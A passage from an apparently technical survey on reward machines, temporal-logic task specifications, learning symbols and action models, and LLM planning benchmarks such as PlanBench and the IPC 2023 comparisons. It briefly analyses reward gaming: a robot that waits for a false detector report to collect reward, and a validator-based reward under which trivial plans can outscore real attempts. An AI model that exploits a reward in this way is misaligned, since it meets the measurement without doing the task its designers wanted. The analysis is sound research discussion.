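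Refinement also can't repair a formula that is too strict, because it never restores an excluded run. In a 100-step episode, only boats that touch no tile satisfy the original boat formula, so only those boats, if any, could satisfy a sound refinement of it.

### Finding and fixing mistakes

Someone who prefers formulas can accept that people misread them and still argue that a wrong formula is easier to find and correct than a wrong reward. The boat race partly supports this. Four short traces exposed the formula's faults without any training. A program could also have found them. If a tester adds G ¬right to the original formula and asks for a run on the track that satisfies both, the program can return the run in which the boat stays parked.

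Siu's participants had to consider every plan a specification allowed, but a program can search those plans and show a few unusual ones. The manager then only has to decide whether she wants a boat that behaves like that, which takes no knowledge of logic. Siu and colleagues recommend testing displays that show example runs next to the specification. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool of this kind, STL Debugger, in which users write a formula, inspect examples, see where it differs from what they meant and revise it. The researchers found it useful for their own formulas about dangerous traffic situations, even with their background in logic, though this finding comes from their experience rather than a controlled test.

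A designer can also inspect a reward without training an agent, as the short calculation for the shuttling boat showed. But the designer can check a formula against each run separately, whereas a run's total reward means little until it is compared with the totals of other possible runs. In a large or unfamiliar environment, the designer may not know what those runs are, and then often discovers the loophole only from the trained agent's behaviour.

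Formulas are also safer to correct than rewards in one respect. Joining a new condition to a formula with "and" can only exclude runs, so it can't reopen a loophole that an earlier condition closed. Changing a penalty can alter every trade-off in the reward. In both cases the agent usually has to train again, unless its policy takes formulas as input.

The claim that formulas make agents easier to predict is weaker. A formula describes what all successful runs have in common, but not which of them the agent will choose or how often it will fail. Neither Greenman's nor Siu's group compared formulas with reward functions, so their results don't show that people would do better with rewards. The evidence supports having people check formulas with the help of programs and examples rather than approve them by reading them, though these checks cover only what the propositions describe.

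## Where do the symbols and action models come from?

A formula about coffee, the office and plants can guide a robot only if some component detects when each proposition is true. In the examples so far, the labelling function was always correct, and the planners mostly had a correct action model. In a real office, the labels come from cameras and other sensors, and their errors can do more damage than one would expect from the error rate.

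Suppose the robot's detector falsely reports coffee on 1% of steps. The chance of at least one false report in 50 steps is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. One false report moves the automaton from "no coffee" to "carrying", and no later label moves it back. The robot then drives to the office with an empty gripper, and the automaton enters "delivered". A plant detector with the same error rate would put the automaton in "failed" on about 39% of harmless 50-step runs.

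A learner can also exploit the detector's errors. If the training reward depends on the detector's labels, a robot next to the office can wait for a false report and then go in. With γ = 0.99 and no failed moves, waiting is worth about 0.50, while actually completing an 80-step errand is worth 0.45.

### Tracking a belief over automaton states

A detector that is right 99% of the time can still be wrong in half of its coffee reports. If the robot spends equal time in each of the 100 cells, it will be at the coffee machine on about 100 of every 10,000 steps, and the detector will correctly report coffee on 99 of them. It will also falsely report coffee on 99 of the other 9,900 steps. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* does the same calculation for a 12 by 9 grid with two coffee machines, where a coffee report is correct 65% of the time.

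The robot can allow for this by keeping a probability b(u) for each automaton state u instead of committing to one state. If P(σ) is the probability that σ is the true set of propositions at this step, the update is

b′(u′) = Σ b(u) · P(σ), over all u and σ with δ(u, σ) = u′

A robot that is sure it has no coffee and then gets a 65% credible report that it is carrying coffee assigns 0.65 to "carrying" and 0.35 to "no coffee". Its policy receives these numbers along with the robot's cell, so the robot can learn to look for better evidence before setting off for the office.

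But this update treats each step as a separate chance to find coffee. If the robot stays in the same cell and gets the same report twice more, its belief in "carrying" rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96, although it has learned nothing new. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with a mining robot that has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but can't reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. They compared three methods.

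| Method | What the robot tracks | What it learned to do in the mine |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | The single automaton state that follows from its best guess about each label | Dig in a nearby cell that looks 60% likely to be gold but contains pyrite, then go straight to the depot |
| Independent updating | A belief, updated at each step by the formula above | Dig in the same cell again and again |
| Temporal dependency modelling | A belief predicted from the whole history | Dig in several different cells |

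When a cell has a 30% chance of containing gold, independent updating treats each dig there as a separate 30% chance. The belief that gold has been found after k digs is then 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is 83% after five digs. The true probability stays at 30%, because digging again doesn't change whether the cell contains gold.

The same faults appeared in two simulations with camera images. In one, a car with only a forward-facing camera had to fetch a package without running a red light. Under the naive method, it often reversed through the junction, where it couldn't observe the light. In the other, a cleaning robot had to make sure a kitchen was clean before leaving the house. With independent updating, it often stayed in the entrance hall while its belief that the chores were already done kept rising.

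An agent using temporal dependency modelling learned about as fast as one with the true labels and reached a similar final reward in all four test environments. Li and colleagues prove that the choice of detector doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, so in theory a learner with enough memory could do without a detector. In practice, a learner that had memory but no access to the reward machine's structure made little progress in any of the environments.

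However, the successful method needs more information in training. Outside the mine, it used a neural network trained on 2,000 episodes labelled with the true automaton states. That network works for only one reward machine, so a new errand may require new labelled data. This reduces the benefit of stating the errand as a formula.

### Inferring the reward machine from experience

If nobody has written a reward machine, the agent can look for one that explains the rewards it has received. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) alternates between this search and Q-learning. The agent starts with a guessed machine and learns a policy for it. When an episode's rewards contradict the guess, the agent adds the episode to a sample and infers the smallest machine that fits the whole sample, trying one state first, then two, and so on. It keeps what it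 has learned for any state of the old machine that has an equivalent in the new one.

Suppose the robot has recorded two short traces, with the plants left out:

{office}, with a reward of 0

{coffee}, {office}, with rewards of 0 and 1

A machine with one state can't fit both traces, because it would have to give a reward of both 0 and 1 for {office}. A machine with two states can, if {coffee} leads from the initial state to a state in which {office} gives a reward of 1. But these traces don't determine what happens after a second {coffee}. One machine that fits them stays in its second state, and another returns to its initial state. They differ on the trace {coffee}, {coffee}, {office}, which the robot will eventually record, because one move in ten fails and leaves it at the coffee machine for another step. If the last reward in that trace is 1, the machine that returns to its initial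 state is wrong.

The search is difficult because the number of candidates grows quickly. With n states and m labels, there are n^(nm) possible transition tables. For four labels, that is 256 tables with two states and 10⁴⁰ with ten.

The smallest reward machine that fits the traces can also be misleading. If the agent can reach the office only by way of the coffee machine, a one-state reward machine that rewards entering the office fits every trace, and *Robust Reward Machine Learning* points out that methods based on minimal machines will choose it. If someone later opens a second door to the office, the learned reward machine will reward the agent for entering the office without coffee.

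When an agent can't observe everything, even the correct rewards may not show what it has to remember. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with three rooms along a hallway. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear in the blue or the green room, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for eating it. The agent can observe only the room it is in. A one-state reward machine that gives a reward of 1 for eating a cookie describes the rewards perfectly but doesn't help the agent remember where the cookie is.

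They therefore look for the machine that best predicts the next label. Let N(u, σ) be the set of labels that have ever followed label σ while the machine was in state u. The program limits the number of machine states and minimises

Σ log |N(uₜ, σₜ)|, over all steps t of all recorded traces

Suppose the agent pressed the button, found the blue room empty and went back to the hallway. A one-state machine allows five possible labels for the next room: orange, blue with or without a cookie, and green with or without a cookie. Its score is log 5, or 1.61, and lower scores are better. A machine with a state for "the cookie is in the green room" allows only three: orange, blue without a cookie and green with one. Its score is log 3, or 1.10, so the search favours machines that store useful facts.

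A machine is *perfect* if the next observation and reward depend only on the current observation, machine state and action. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for such a machine is also optimal for the original problem. They also prove that, with unlimited varied experience, any perfect machine within the size limit minimises the sum. A machine that minimises the sum may not be perfect, because the sum depends only on which labels can follow, not on how likely they are.

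They tested four search methods on 120 problems with a limit of ten minutes each. Exact solvers did best on small training sets. On larger sets, with up to a million recorded steps, a simple local search usually did best. It repeatedly changes one transition and restarts from a random machine when it gets stuck. In three environments of this kind, agents that learned a reward machine and a policy together clearly outperformed standard deep learners with recurrent neural networks. But people still supplied the detectors for the room colours, the button and the cookies.

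*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) infers a reward machine from partial observations of an agent that behaves optimally, without observing any rewards. This could help when an expert can demonstrate a task but nobody has written a reward for it.

### Learning the machine from noisy labels

Detector errors are especially harmful while the machine is still being inferred. If the detector misses the coffee on one successful errand, the trace contains {office} with a reward of 1 and no {coffee} before it. No correct machine is consistent with that trace, so a program that has to fit every trace will add extra structure to the machine to account for the error.

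Prob-IRM, the method in *Robust Reward Machine Learning*, can leave some traces unexplained. It turns each uncertain trace into ten possible clean ones, drawing each label according to its probability. It then looks for a machine that keeps down both the length of its rules and the penalties for traces it doesn't fit. More frequent traces carry larger penalties, so the method can usually ignore a rare detector error.

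The researchers tested Prob-IRM on office errands and on the task of touching moving balls in a given order. In the main tests, they added noise only to the sensors for the first item an agent needed, whose reports were 100%, 90% or 80% credible. On the coffee errand, Prob-IRM eventually performed as well at every noise level as an agent with a correct handwritten machine, but took longer to reach that performance. A similar method that assumes perfect labels worked well without noise but much worse with it.

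With 80% credible sensors, the agents learned to visit up to three places in order. Their performance began to fall with four places and dropped sharply with five, because error-free records of success became rare. Prob-IRM also assumes that the agent always knows for certain whether an episode has ended and whether it succeeded. A person watching the robot could provide this information, but the method would then rely on that person never misjudging the most important fact, whether the robot succeeded.

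Unexpectedly, Prob-IRM did better than the handwritten machine when all the relevant sensors on the coffee errand were noisy. Under the handwritten machine, small probabilities of coffee and office added up on every step until the agent wrongly believed that it had finished. This belief built up more slowly under the learned machine. The correct description of a task is therefore not always the best one to use with unreliable sensors.

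### Deriving symbols from skills

Everything so far depends on people choosing the propositions. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, start instead from an agent's skills, such as driving to the machine or filling a cup, and work out which symbols a planner needs in order to combine them.

Each skill o has a precondition set I(o), which contains all the detailed physical states in which the skill works. Im(Z, o) is the set of states the robot might be in after using the skill from somewhere in Z. A planner that begins with the set of possible starting states Z₀ can check a plan o₁, o₂, …, oₙ by computing

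Zᵢ = Im(Zᵢ₋₁, oᵢ)

and checking at every step that

Zᵢ₋₁ ⊆ I(oᵢ)

The plan is certain to work if and only if every check succeeds. Suppose the robot can fill a cup anywhere within 30 centimetres of the machine. If its driving skill always stops within 20 centimetres of the machine, the robot can drive there and fill the cup. If the driving skill may stop up to 50 centimetres away, the plan can fail.

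These checks use only the preconditions and effects of skills, so symbols for those sets are sufficient for planning. They are also necessary. If a vocabulary used the single symbol "near the machine" for both 25 and 40 centimetres, a planner would be wrong about whether the cup could be filled from one of those distances. The same three researchers made this argument in the earlier *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning*, and noted that the result can be converted into PDDL.

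This approach also provides the labelling function. The robot can try to fill the cup from many positions, record where it succeeds and train a classifier on the results. The classifier then detects when the new symbol holds, so nobody has to decide in advance what "near" means.

A robot's skills determine which symbols it needs to predict whether a plan will work, but people may need others to state their wishes. If the robot can drive over a plant as easily as over a doormat, none of its skills depends on the difference. The derived vocabulary has no symbol for plants, so the manager can't express her rule in it. She would have to add a plant detector herself.

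The symbols may also be useless in other tasks. *Learning Portable Representations* argues that they are specific to the task in which the agent learned them. For example, a classifier that recognises the right place by its coordinates won't find the coffee machine in another building, but one that uses what the robot senses around it, such as the distance to the nearest machine, has a better chance.

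### Learning what actions do

Once a robot has symbols, it can learn an action model from records of what happened. The main difficulty is that records of successful actions are rarely enough to determine which facts must be true for an action to work. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (2021) gives the extreme example of a model with the right effects for every action but no preconditions. This model is consistent with every successful record, but a planner that uses it may produce plans that fail, such as filling a cup in the corridor.

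Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, take the opposite approach and permit an action only when the records guarantee that it will work. Suppose the robot has filled a cup twice. Both times, it was at the machine, it had a cup, and the kitchen door was open, but the light was on only the first time. The light can't be a precondition, but each of the other three facts might be, so a cautious model requires all three. Any plan the robot's planner finds with this model is certain to reach the goal. But the robot won't fill a cup when the door is closed until it has a record of someone doing so.

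Because of this caution, the planner may fail to find a plan when one exists. Stern and Juba show that the number of records needed to make this unlikely grows at a manageable rate. For example, if 100 irrelevant facts are each true half the time, independently of one another, about 50 of them still look like preconditions after one record. After ten records, there is a 91% chance that none do.

A failed attempt can show that a fact is a precondition. If the robot tries the fill action at the machine with the door open but no cup, and fails, the missing cup must be the reason. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) uses such evidence to keep two models. The pessimistic model requires every fact that might be a precondition, and the optimistic model requires only the facts shown to be preconditions. A plan from the pessimistic model will work. If even the optimistic model yields no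 plan, the goal cannot be reached. If only the optimistic model yields a plan, the robot can try that plan as an experiment.

The safety guarantee depends on correct records. If the cup detector fails during one successful filling, the cautious learner drops the cup from its requirements for filling, and its plans may then fail. "Safe" here means only that the plan won't fail, so a plan that reaches the office by going over a plant counts as safe unless the goal rules it out.

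### Choosing the language before the learning

A neural network can learn its own internal representation, as MuZero does. Many researchers hope that a suitable architecture will bias a network toward representing objects and relations, even if no one specifies them. In *Target Languages (vs. Inductive Biases) for Learning to Act and Plan*, Geffner (2021) objects that the notion of such a bias is often too vague to give researchers much guidance. He would first choose a formal language with a known meaning, then have the program learn representations in it.

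His main reason is generalisation. Researchers usually have to test a network's representation to find out whether it will work for a larger problem. A rule in a formal language applies to problems of any size, as long as its terms are defined for them, and people can try to prove that it works. LTL2Action's collapse on unfamiliar formulas gives this argument some support, because its network had to learn what the temporal operators mean.

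Geffner, Blai Bonet and others have used this approach to learn *general policies*, which solve a whole class of planning problems. A general policy for delivering any number of cups needs only four features: whether the robot is holding a cup, the distance to the nearest undelivered cup, the distance to the office and the number of undelivered cups.

| Situation | What the next action must achieve |
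|---|---|
| No cup in the gripper, and the nearest undelivered cup is in another cell | Reduce the distance to that cup |
| No cup in the gripper, and an undelivered cup is in the same cell | Pick it up |
| A cup in the gripper, and the robot is outside the office | Reduce the distance to the office |
| A cup in the gripper, and the robot is in the office | Put the cup down, which reduces the number of undelivered cups by one |

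If moves never fail, the robot can reduce a distance only a limited number of times before it arrives, and each cup it brings to the office leaves one fewer to deliver. The policy therefore works for any number of cups on a grid of any size, as long as the robot can reach every cup. A program can search small solved problems for such features and rules, much as other programs search traces for a small reward machine.

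Someone who accepts Sutton's argument from scale could object that a target language is another form of built-in human knowledge. Geffner can answer that a general logical language contains no facts about coffee or offices. For him, the language defines what the program should learn, and deep learning may be a good way to learn it. But someone still has to choose the language and its basic predicates.

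### Asking a vision-language model for predicates

Vision-language models are pretrained on images and text, so they connect many ordinary words with pictures. Researchers use them to invent predicates, which are propositions with places for objects, such as "cup ?c is full". In *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025), a vision-language model supplies predicates for a symbolic world model that a planner can search, and is used to evaluate from images whether those predicates are true. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) combines pretrained models with deep learning of predicates, and *ViPlan* (2025) is a benchmark for visual planning with symbolic predicates.

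The manager would gain most from predicates she can name herself. She can add "the robot is on a plant" in plain English, even if no skill or demonstration depends on plants. Symbols derived from skills would leave this predicate out, but it helps only if the model recognises plants reliably in her office.

Li and colleagues ran a small test of this idea in the traffic-light simulation. They described the propositions in text and asked GPT-4o, without special training, to judge from images whether each one was true. When they used its answers to track the reward machine's state on 100 recorded runs, the results were nearly as good as those from a network trained on correctly labelled data. This is encouraging, but the images came from a simple grid world, and the comparison covered only the naive method and independent updating. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models should recognise more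 objects.

Even a better recognition model can repeat its errors. If it mistakes a fern for a rug, it will probably make the same mistake in every image from that angle, so running it on ten such images provides little more evidence than running it on one. Viewing the plant from another side or using a different kind of sensor would provide more. Before relying on the formula, the manager can drive the robot past every plant in the building and check the labels. She has to repeat the check when someone brings in a new plant.

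## Can large pretrained models replace symbolic planners?

If a pretrained model that can recognise a cup and understand "bring me a coffee" could also work out the steps, the manager would need neither a planner nor a formal goal. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that large language models (LLMs) can neither plan by themselves nor check plans.

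According to Kambhampati and colleagues, planning requires knowledge of what actions do and the ability to combine actions that may interfere with each other. Language models have plenty of this knowledge. But suppose the robot's gripper holds only one item and the manager wants her coffee and her mail. The plan "fetch the coffee, fetch the mail, go to the office" sounds sensible, but the robot can't pick up the mail while it is holding the cup. Kambhampati and colleagues thought that models mostly recall plans for similar problems. One of their reasons was that a model spends the same time on each word however hard the question is. This reason is weaker now, because newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

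Their main evidence came from PlanBench, a set of test problems the group published in 2023. In one of its domains, Blocksworld, the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time. The best model they tested, Claude 3 Opus, solved 59% of 600 Blocksworld problems, and GPT-4 solved 35%. When the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, which makes no difference to a symbolic planner, Claude 3 Opus solved none and GPT-4 solved one. GPT-4 was also no better at checking solutions to graph-colouring puzzles than at finding them. Letting it criticise its own answers made its results worse, because it rejected correct colourings it had already found.

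### A generator and its checkers

Kambhampati and colleagues therefore proposed LLM-Modulo, a loop in which a language model generates plans and other programs check them. For a PDDL problem, the checker can be VAL, a standard program that steps through a plan using the action model, checking every precondition and, at the end, the goal. In the mail example, VAL would report that the gripper was not empty at the second pickup. A controller would add this error to the next prompt, and the model might then generate a plan that delivers the coffee first.

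Other checkers can test a budget or a timetable, and a language model can judge style. People help write the action model once per domain and clarify the request once per problem, but they take no part in the loop itself.

Every plan that VAL accepts is valid in the action model, but the loop finds a plan only if the language model generates a valid one. With VAL as the checker, the success rate rose to 82% in Blocksworld within 15 rounds and to 70% in a logistics domain. It reached only about 10% in Blocksworld with disguised names.

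### Frontier models on planning problems

Those scores are for models from 2024 and earlier. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested newer models on 360 problems, 45 for each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. They generated new problems to reduce the risk that the answers were in the models' training data. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, while the new Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks and can take more than 1,000 steps.

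Each model received the PDDL files, solved examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each problem, without tools, and VAL checked its answer. Any valid plan counted, however long. Three planners worked on the same problems, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each. LAMA, a common baseline, solved 204 problems. DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which won two tracks of the 2023 competition, solved 227 and 234.

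The current version of the paper includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from 2026. The next table compares Gemini with Scorpion Maidu. For the last column, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name in the problems with a random string.

| Domain (45 problems each) | Size | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 5–477 blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 |
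| Childsnack | 4–284 children | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 12–899 tiles | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | 1–470 lift passengers | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 1–29 rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 1–78 boxes | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | 1–474 spanners | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 3–49 vehicles | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | | 234 | 245 | 231 |

GPT-5 solved 205 problems with the original names and 152 with random ones. DeepSeek-R1 solved 157 and 93, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and 0, and GPT-3.5 solved none.

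Gemini's lead of 11 problems is small for a test with one attempt per problem, and it depends on the choice of domains. Childsnack involves making and serving sandwiches, and Spanner involves collecting tools and tightening nuts, so plans in both repeat the same few actions. In the other six domains, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 problems and Gemini 156. Using the better of the two in each domain would have solved 279.

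Random names no longer cause a collapse in performance, at least for the strongest model. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it still recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, so it may have remembered methods for solving them. But random names reduced the number of problems it solved by a net seven in those four domains and by seven in the four it didn't recognise, so recognition can't explain most of its success.

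*SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports that a classical planner did much worse than a language model. GPT-5.2 solved all 48 Blocksworld problems and all 48 problems in Grippers, another standard domain, in about 102 seconds each. Fast Downward, a widely used planner, solved 13 and 7 of them, respectively, within 300 seconds. The researchers deliberately chose problems that were hard for classical planners, and their time limit was a sixth of Corrêa's.

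Blocksworld problems can also be solved with a simple recipe, putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often followed it. A model that knows the recipe hardly needs to search, while a general planner starts each problem without it. Knowing recipes is useful in an office, where most errands are routine. It helps less in Sokoban, where pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable, and Scorpion Maidu did better there.

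These results refute the claim that language models can't produce plans for classical problems. They don't settle the claim about checking, because Corrêa and colleagues used VAL instead of asking the models to judge their own plans. Gemini failed on 115 of the 360 problems, and a user without a checker wouldn't know which answers to trust. VAL requires an action model, so the manager still needs one even if a language model replaces the planner.

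The planners also need far less computing power. They typically solve a problem within seconds on one processor core, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. A language model's failure to find a plan doesn't show that none exists. Corrêa and colleagues add that classical planners have a decisive advantage when the plan must be as short as possible.

### Models that write for a planner

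A language model can also write the input for a planner, which then does the search. In the simplest version, the action model already exists and the language model translates a person's goal into PDDL. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six models on informal requests from video game testers. All six translated more than 92% of the goals correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. The researchers work at the company Filuta AI, and their test covers goals in the company's specialised domain.

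An error in the remaining 4% is hard to catch, as it is in translations into temporal logic. The planner finds a valid plan for the wrong goal and VAL accepts it, because both programs rely only on the formal goal.

Robots must also describe the current situation to the planner. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a vision-language model makes targeted observations, picks out the facts relevant to the task and writes them into a PDDL problem file. A symbolic search then finds the plan. This method succeeded on 94.5% to 99.5% of tasks in VirtualHome, a simulated household, and on 90.3% to 97.8% in ALFWorld, another simulated environment. At every model size, it did substantially better than letting the same kind of model choose actions directly from images. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026) reports a similarly wide margin with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small model. Corrêa's models received a complete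 and correct description of the problem, which a robot rarely has. A planner may therefore help more when the model also has to interpret images.

A language model can instead write a heuristic, a function that estimates how far a state is from the goal. If the task is to deliver cups to an office, the heuristic might add up each undelivered cup's distance from the office, plus two per cup for picking it up and putting it down. The planner explores the states with the lowest estimates first. A bad estimate slows the search, but it can't produce an invalid plan, because the planner still takes the effects of actions from the declared model. The language model writes the function once, and the planner can reuse it for every later problem in the domain.

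In another 2025 paper, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp had language models write several such functions in Python for each domain and kept the one that did best on training problems. The chosen functions solved more new problems than standard general-purpose heuristics. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) also has models write complete policies, which are programs that choose the next action without search. Geffner's four-rule policy for delivering cups is of this kind, except that a search program, not a language model, would find the rules.

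### A validator as the source of reward

Researchers can also use VAL to train a language model. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) did this with a model of 1.7 billion parameters. They first trained it to copy a planner's solutions to problems from ten competition domains. The model then wrote three plans for each problem, VAL scored them, and the training made the plans that scored above their average more likely. The model learns nothing from three plans with the same score, which is why the researchers trained it on the planner's solutions first.

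This method combines planning and reinforcement learning, the two traditions that the coffee robot's designers have to choose between. People declare the actions and the goal in a formal language, as they would for a planner, and the learner improves by trial and error using a numerical reward. VAL computes this reward from the declaration, much as a reward machine does, and accepts any valid plan, not just the one a planner found.

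The designers still had to choose some numbers by hand:

| VAL's verdict | Reward |
|---|---|
| The plan is valid and reaches the goal | 1 |
| The plan is well formed but doesn't reach the goal | 0.1 |
| An action's precondition fails | −0.1 |
| The plan has a syntax error or another fault | 0 |

A short plan that does nothing useful can score 0.1, while a nearly complete plan with one impossible step loses 0.1. A model that can't solve a problem may therefore score better with a short plan whose steps are all possible than by attempting a full solution.

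Before training with the reward from VAL, the model produced valid plans for 52% of the problems in the ten familiar domains. After half a pass through the training problems with this reward, the figure was 80%. Copying alone reached 83% after three full passes and took less computing time overall. On 500 problems from two unfamiliar domains, every version of the model scored 0%. Its plans there mostly satisfied the preconditions but looped or made no progress towards the goal.

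This failure may be due more to the small model and the use of only ten domains than to the method. Corrêa and colleagues gave frontier models examples only from other domains, and the models still solved hundreds of problems. The researchers think GPT-5's large improvement over GPT-4.1 probably came from training on problems that require reasoning, but their experiments don't isolate the cause.

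*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to models that write PDDL from a description in English. The planner Fast Downward tries to solve the result within 60 seconds, and its verdict and error messages guide the training. The verdict alone doesn't establish that the PDDL matches the description. For example, if a model left the plants out of its PDDL for an office, the planner would have an easier problem and the model would still pass.

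### Tower of Hanoi with a robot arm

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) control robots without a separate planner, by turning camera images and an instruction directly into movements. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compares a VLA with a hybrid system. In the simulation, a robot arm plays Tower of Hanoi with blocks. It must move a stack from the left platform to the right, one block at a time, without putting a larger block on a smaller one. This takes at least seven moves with three blocks and at least 15 with four.

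In the hybrid, a classical planner finds the moves and learned controllers carry them out. The VLA was π0, whose weights are public. The researchers trained one version to respond to the single instruction "Play Towers of Hanoi" and gave another a correct plan, one command at a time.

| System | Single move | Three blocks | Four blocks | Energy for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 99% | 95% | 78% | 0.85 MJ |
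| π0 with one instruction | 87% | 34% | 0% | 68.5 MJ |
| π0 with a correct plan | 60% | 0% | 0% | 64.9 MJ |

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued for hybrid systems, draws the broad conclusion from these figures that LLMs are an inefficient way to reason or plan (*Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*). In Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance*, Matthias Scheutz, one of the researchers, says that a neurosymbolic system can apply rules that reduce trial and error.

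The three-block result is weak evidence about planning. If each of seven moves succeeded independently at the system's single-move rate, π0 with one instruction would finish 38% of games and the hybrid 93%, close to the observed rates. Most of the gap could therefore come from how reliably each system grips and places a block. The version of π0 given a correct plan supports this reading, because it had nothing left to plan and still never finished a game. Duggan and colleagues also attribute π0's failures mainly to inaccurate movements.

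The four-block result is better evidence of a difference in generalisation. If π0 chose the right moves and completed each with 87% success, it would still finish about 12% of games. Instead, both versions of π0 tended to repeat the opening of the three-block game, even the version whose instructions specified different moves. The hybrid was trained on 50 demonstrations of single stacking moves and no complete games of any size, while π0 was trained on 300 longer demonstrations.

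But those 50 demonstrations contained information that π0 didn't get. People had labelled the transitions between high-level states, and the data listed the feasible moves. A program derived the PDDL action model from these labels. The hybrid also had a separately trained detector for the blocks' positions, and the user specified the start and the goal as symbolic states. π0 had to infer the rules from images and movements. The hybrid's success shows how much an agent can gain from such information when somebody can supply it, which is easy in Tower of Hanoi because the rules are few and exact.

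Duggan and colleagues also asked three vision-language models to plan from pictures of the start and the goal, with the rules explained in the prompt. GPT-5 produced an optimal plan in 42 of 50 cases and an invalid one in the other eight, while the other two models, which are much smaller, never produced a valid plan. The researchers didn't combine GPT-5's plans with the hybrid's controllers, a test that would have compared a pretrained model with a symbolic planner directly.

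Training π0 for this game took about 40 hours and 80 times as much energy as training the hybrid, which took 34 minutes. The study covers only one game, one simulator and one VLA, so this difference may not hold elsewhere. It also reports 50 test episodes, which can't produce a success rate of exactly 95% if each episode counts once, because 95% of 50 is 47.5.

Tests of newer VLAs on physical robots gave similar results, with smaller differences. *SkipVLA* (2026) adds classical planning to two VLAs, π0.5 and MolmoAct2, for three pick-and-place tasks. The combination succeeded more often and cut the energy used in successful trials by 29% and 52% on average. *NS-VLA* (2026) gives a VLA an explicit sequence of steps with preconditions, which raised the success rate from 40% to 60% over 100 trials per system. In both cases, the symbolic part assists the pretrained model instead of replacing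 it.

### When outcomes are uncertain

Corrêa's problems, like PlanBench's and Belcamino's, are deterministic, so a fixed list of actions is a complete solution and VAL can check it in a single pass. The coffee robot's moves, however, fail 10% of the time. VAL would accept a list of ten moves to the office, but all ten succeed on only 35% of runs. If the robot kept following the list after a failed move, it could turn too early and hit a plant.

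The language model could generate a new plan after each failure, as the classical planner does in FF-Replan, though at GPT-5.2's speed each new plan might take well over a minute. But replanning wouldn't help after the robot fell down the stairs. To avoid the fall, the robot needs a policy based on the probabilities, and a high score on Blocksworld isn't evidence that a language model can produce one.

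Robot arms face uncertainty because a grip can slip. But in the tests on physical robots, a failed grip mostly means trying again, so the tests involve little weighing of risks in advance.

Plans are also harder to check under uncertainty. A checker for policies has to calculate the probability of success over all possible outcomes, or estimate it from many simulated runs. Kambhampati and colleagues allow simulators as checkers, but the guarantee then becomes statistical. A fair test of frontier models would use the probabilistic problems on which planners such as PROST compete, and compare the average reward their policies earn.
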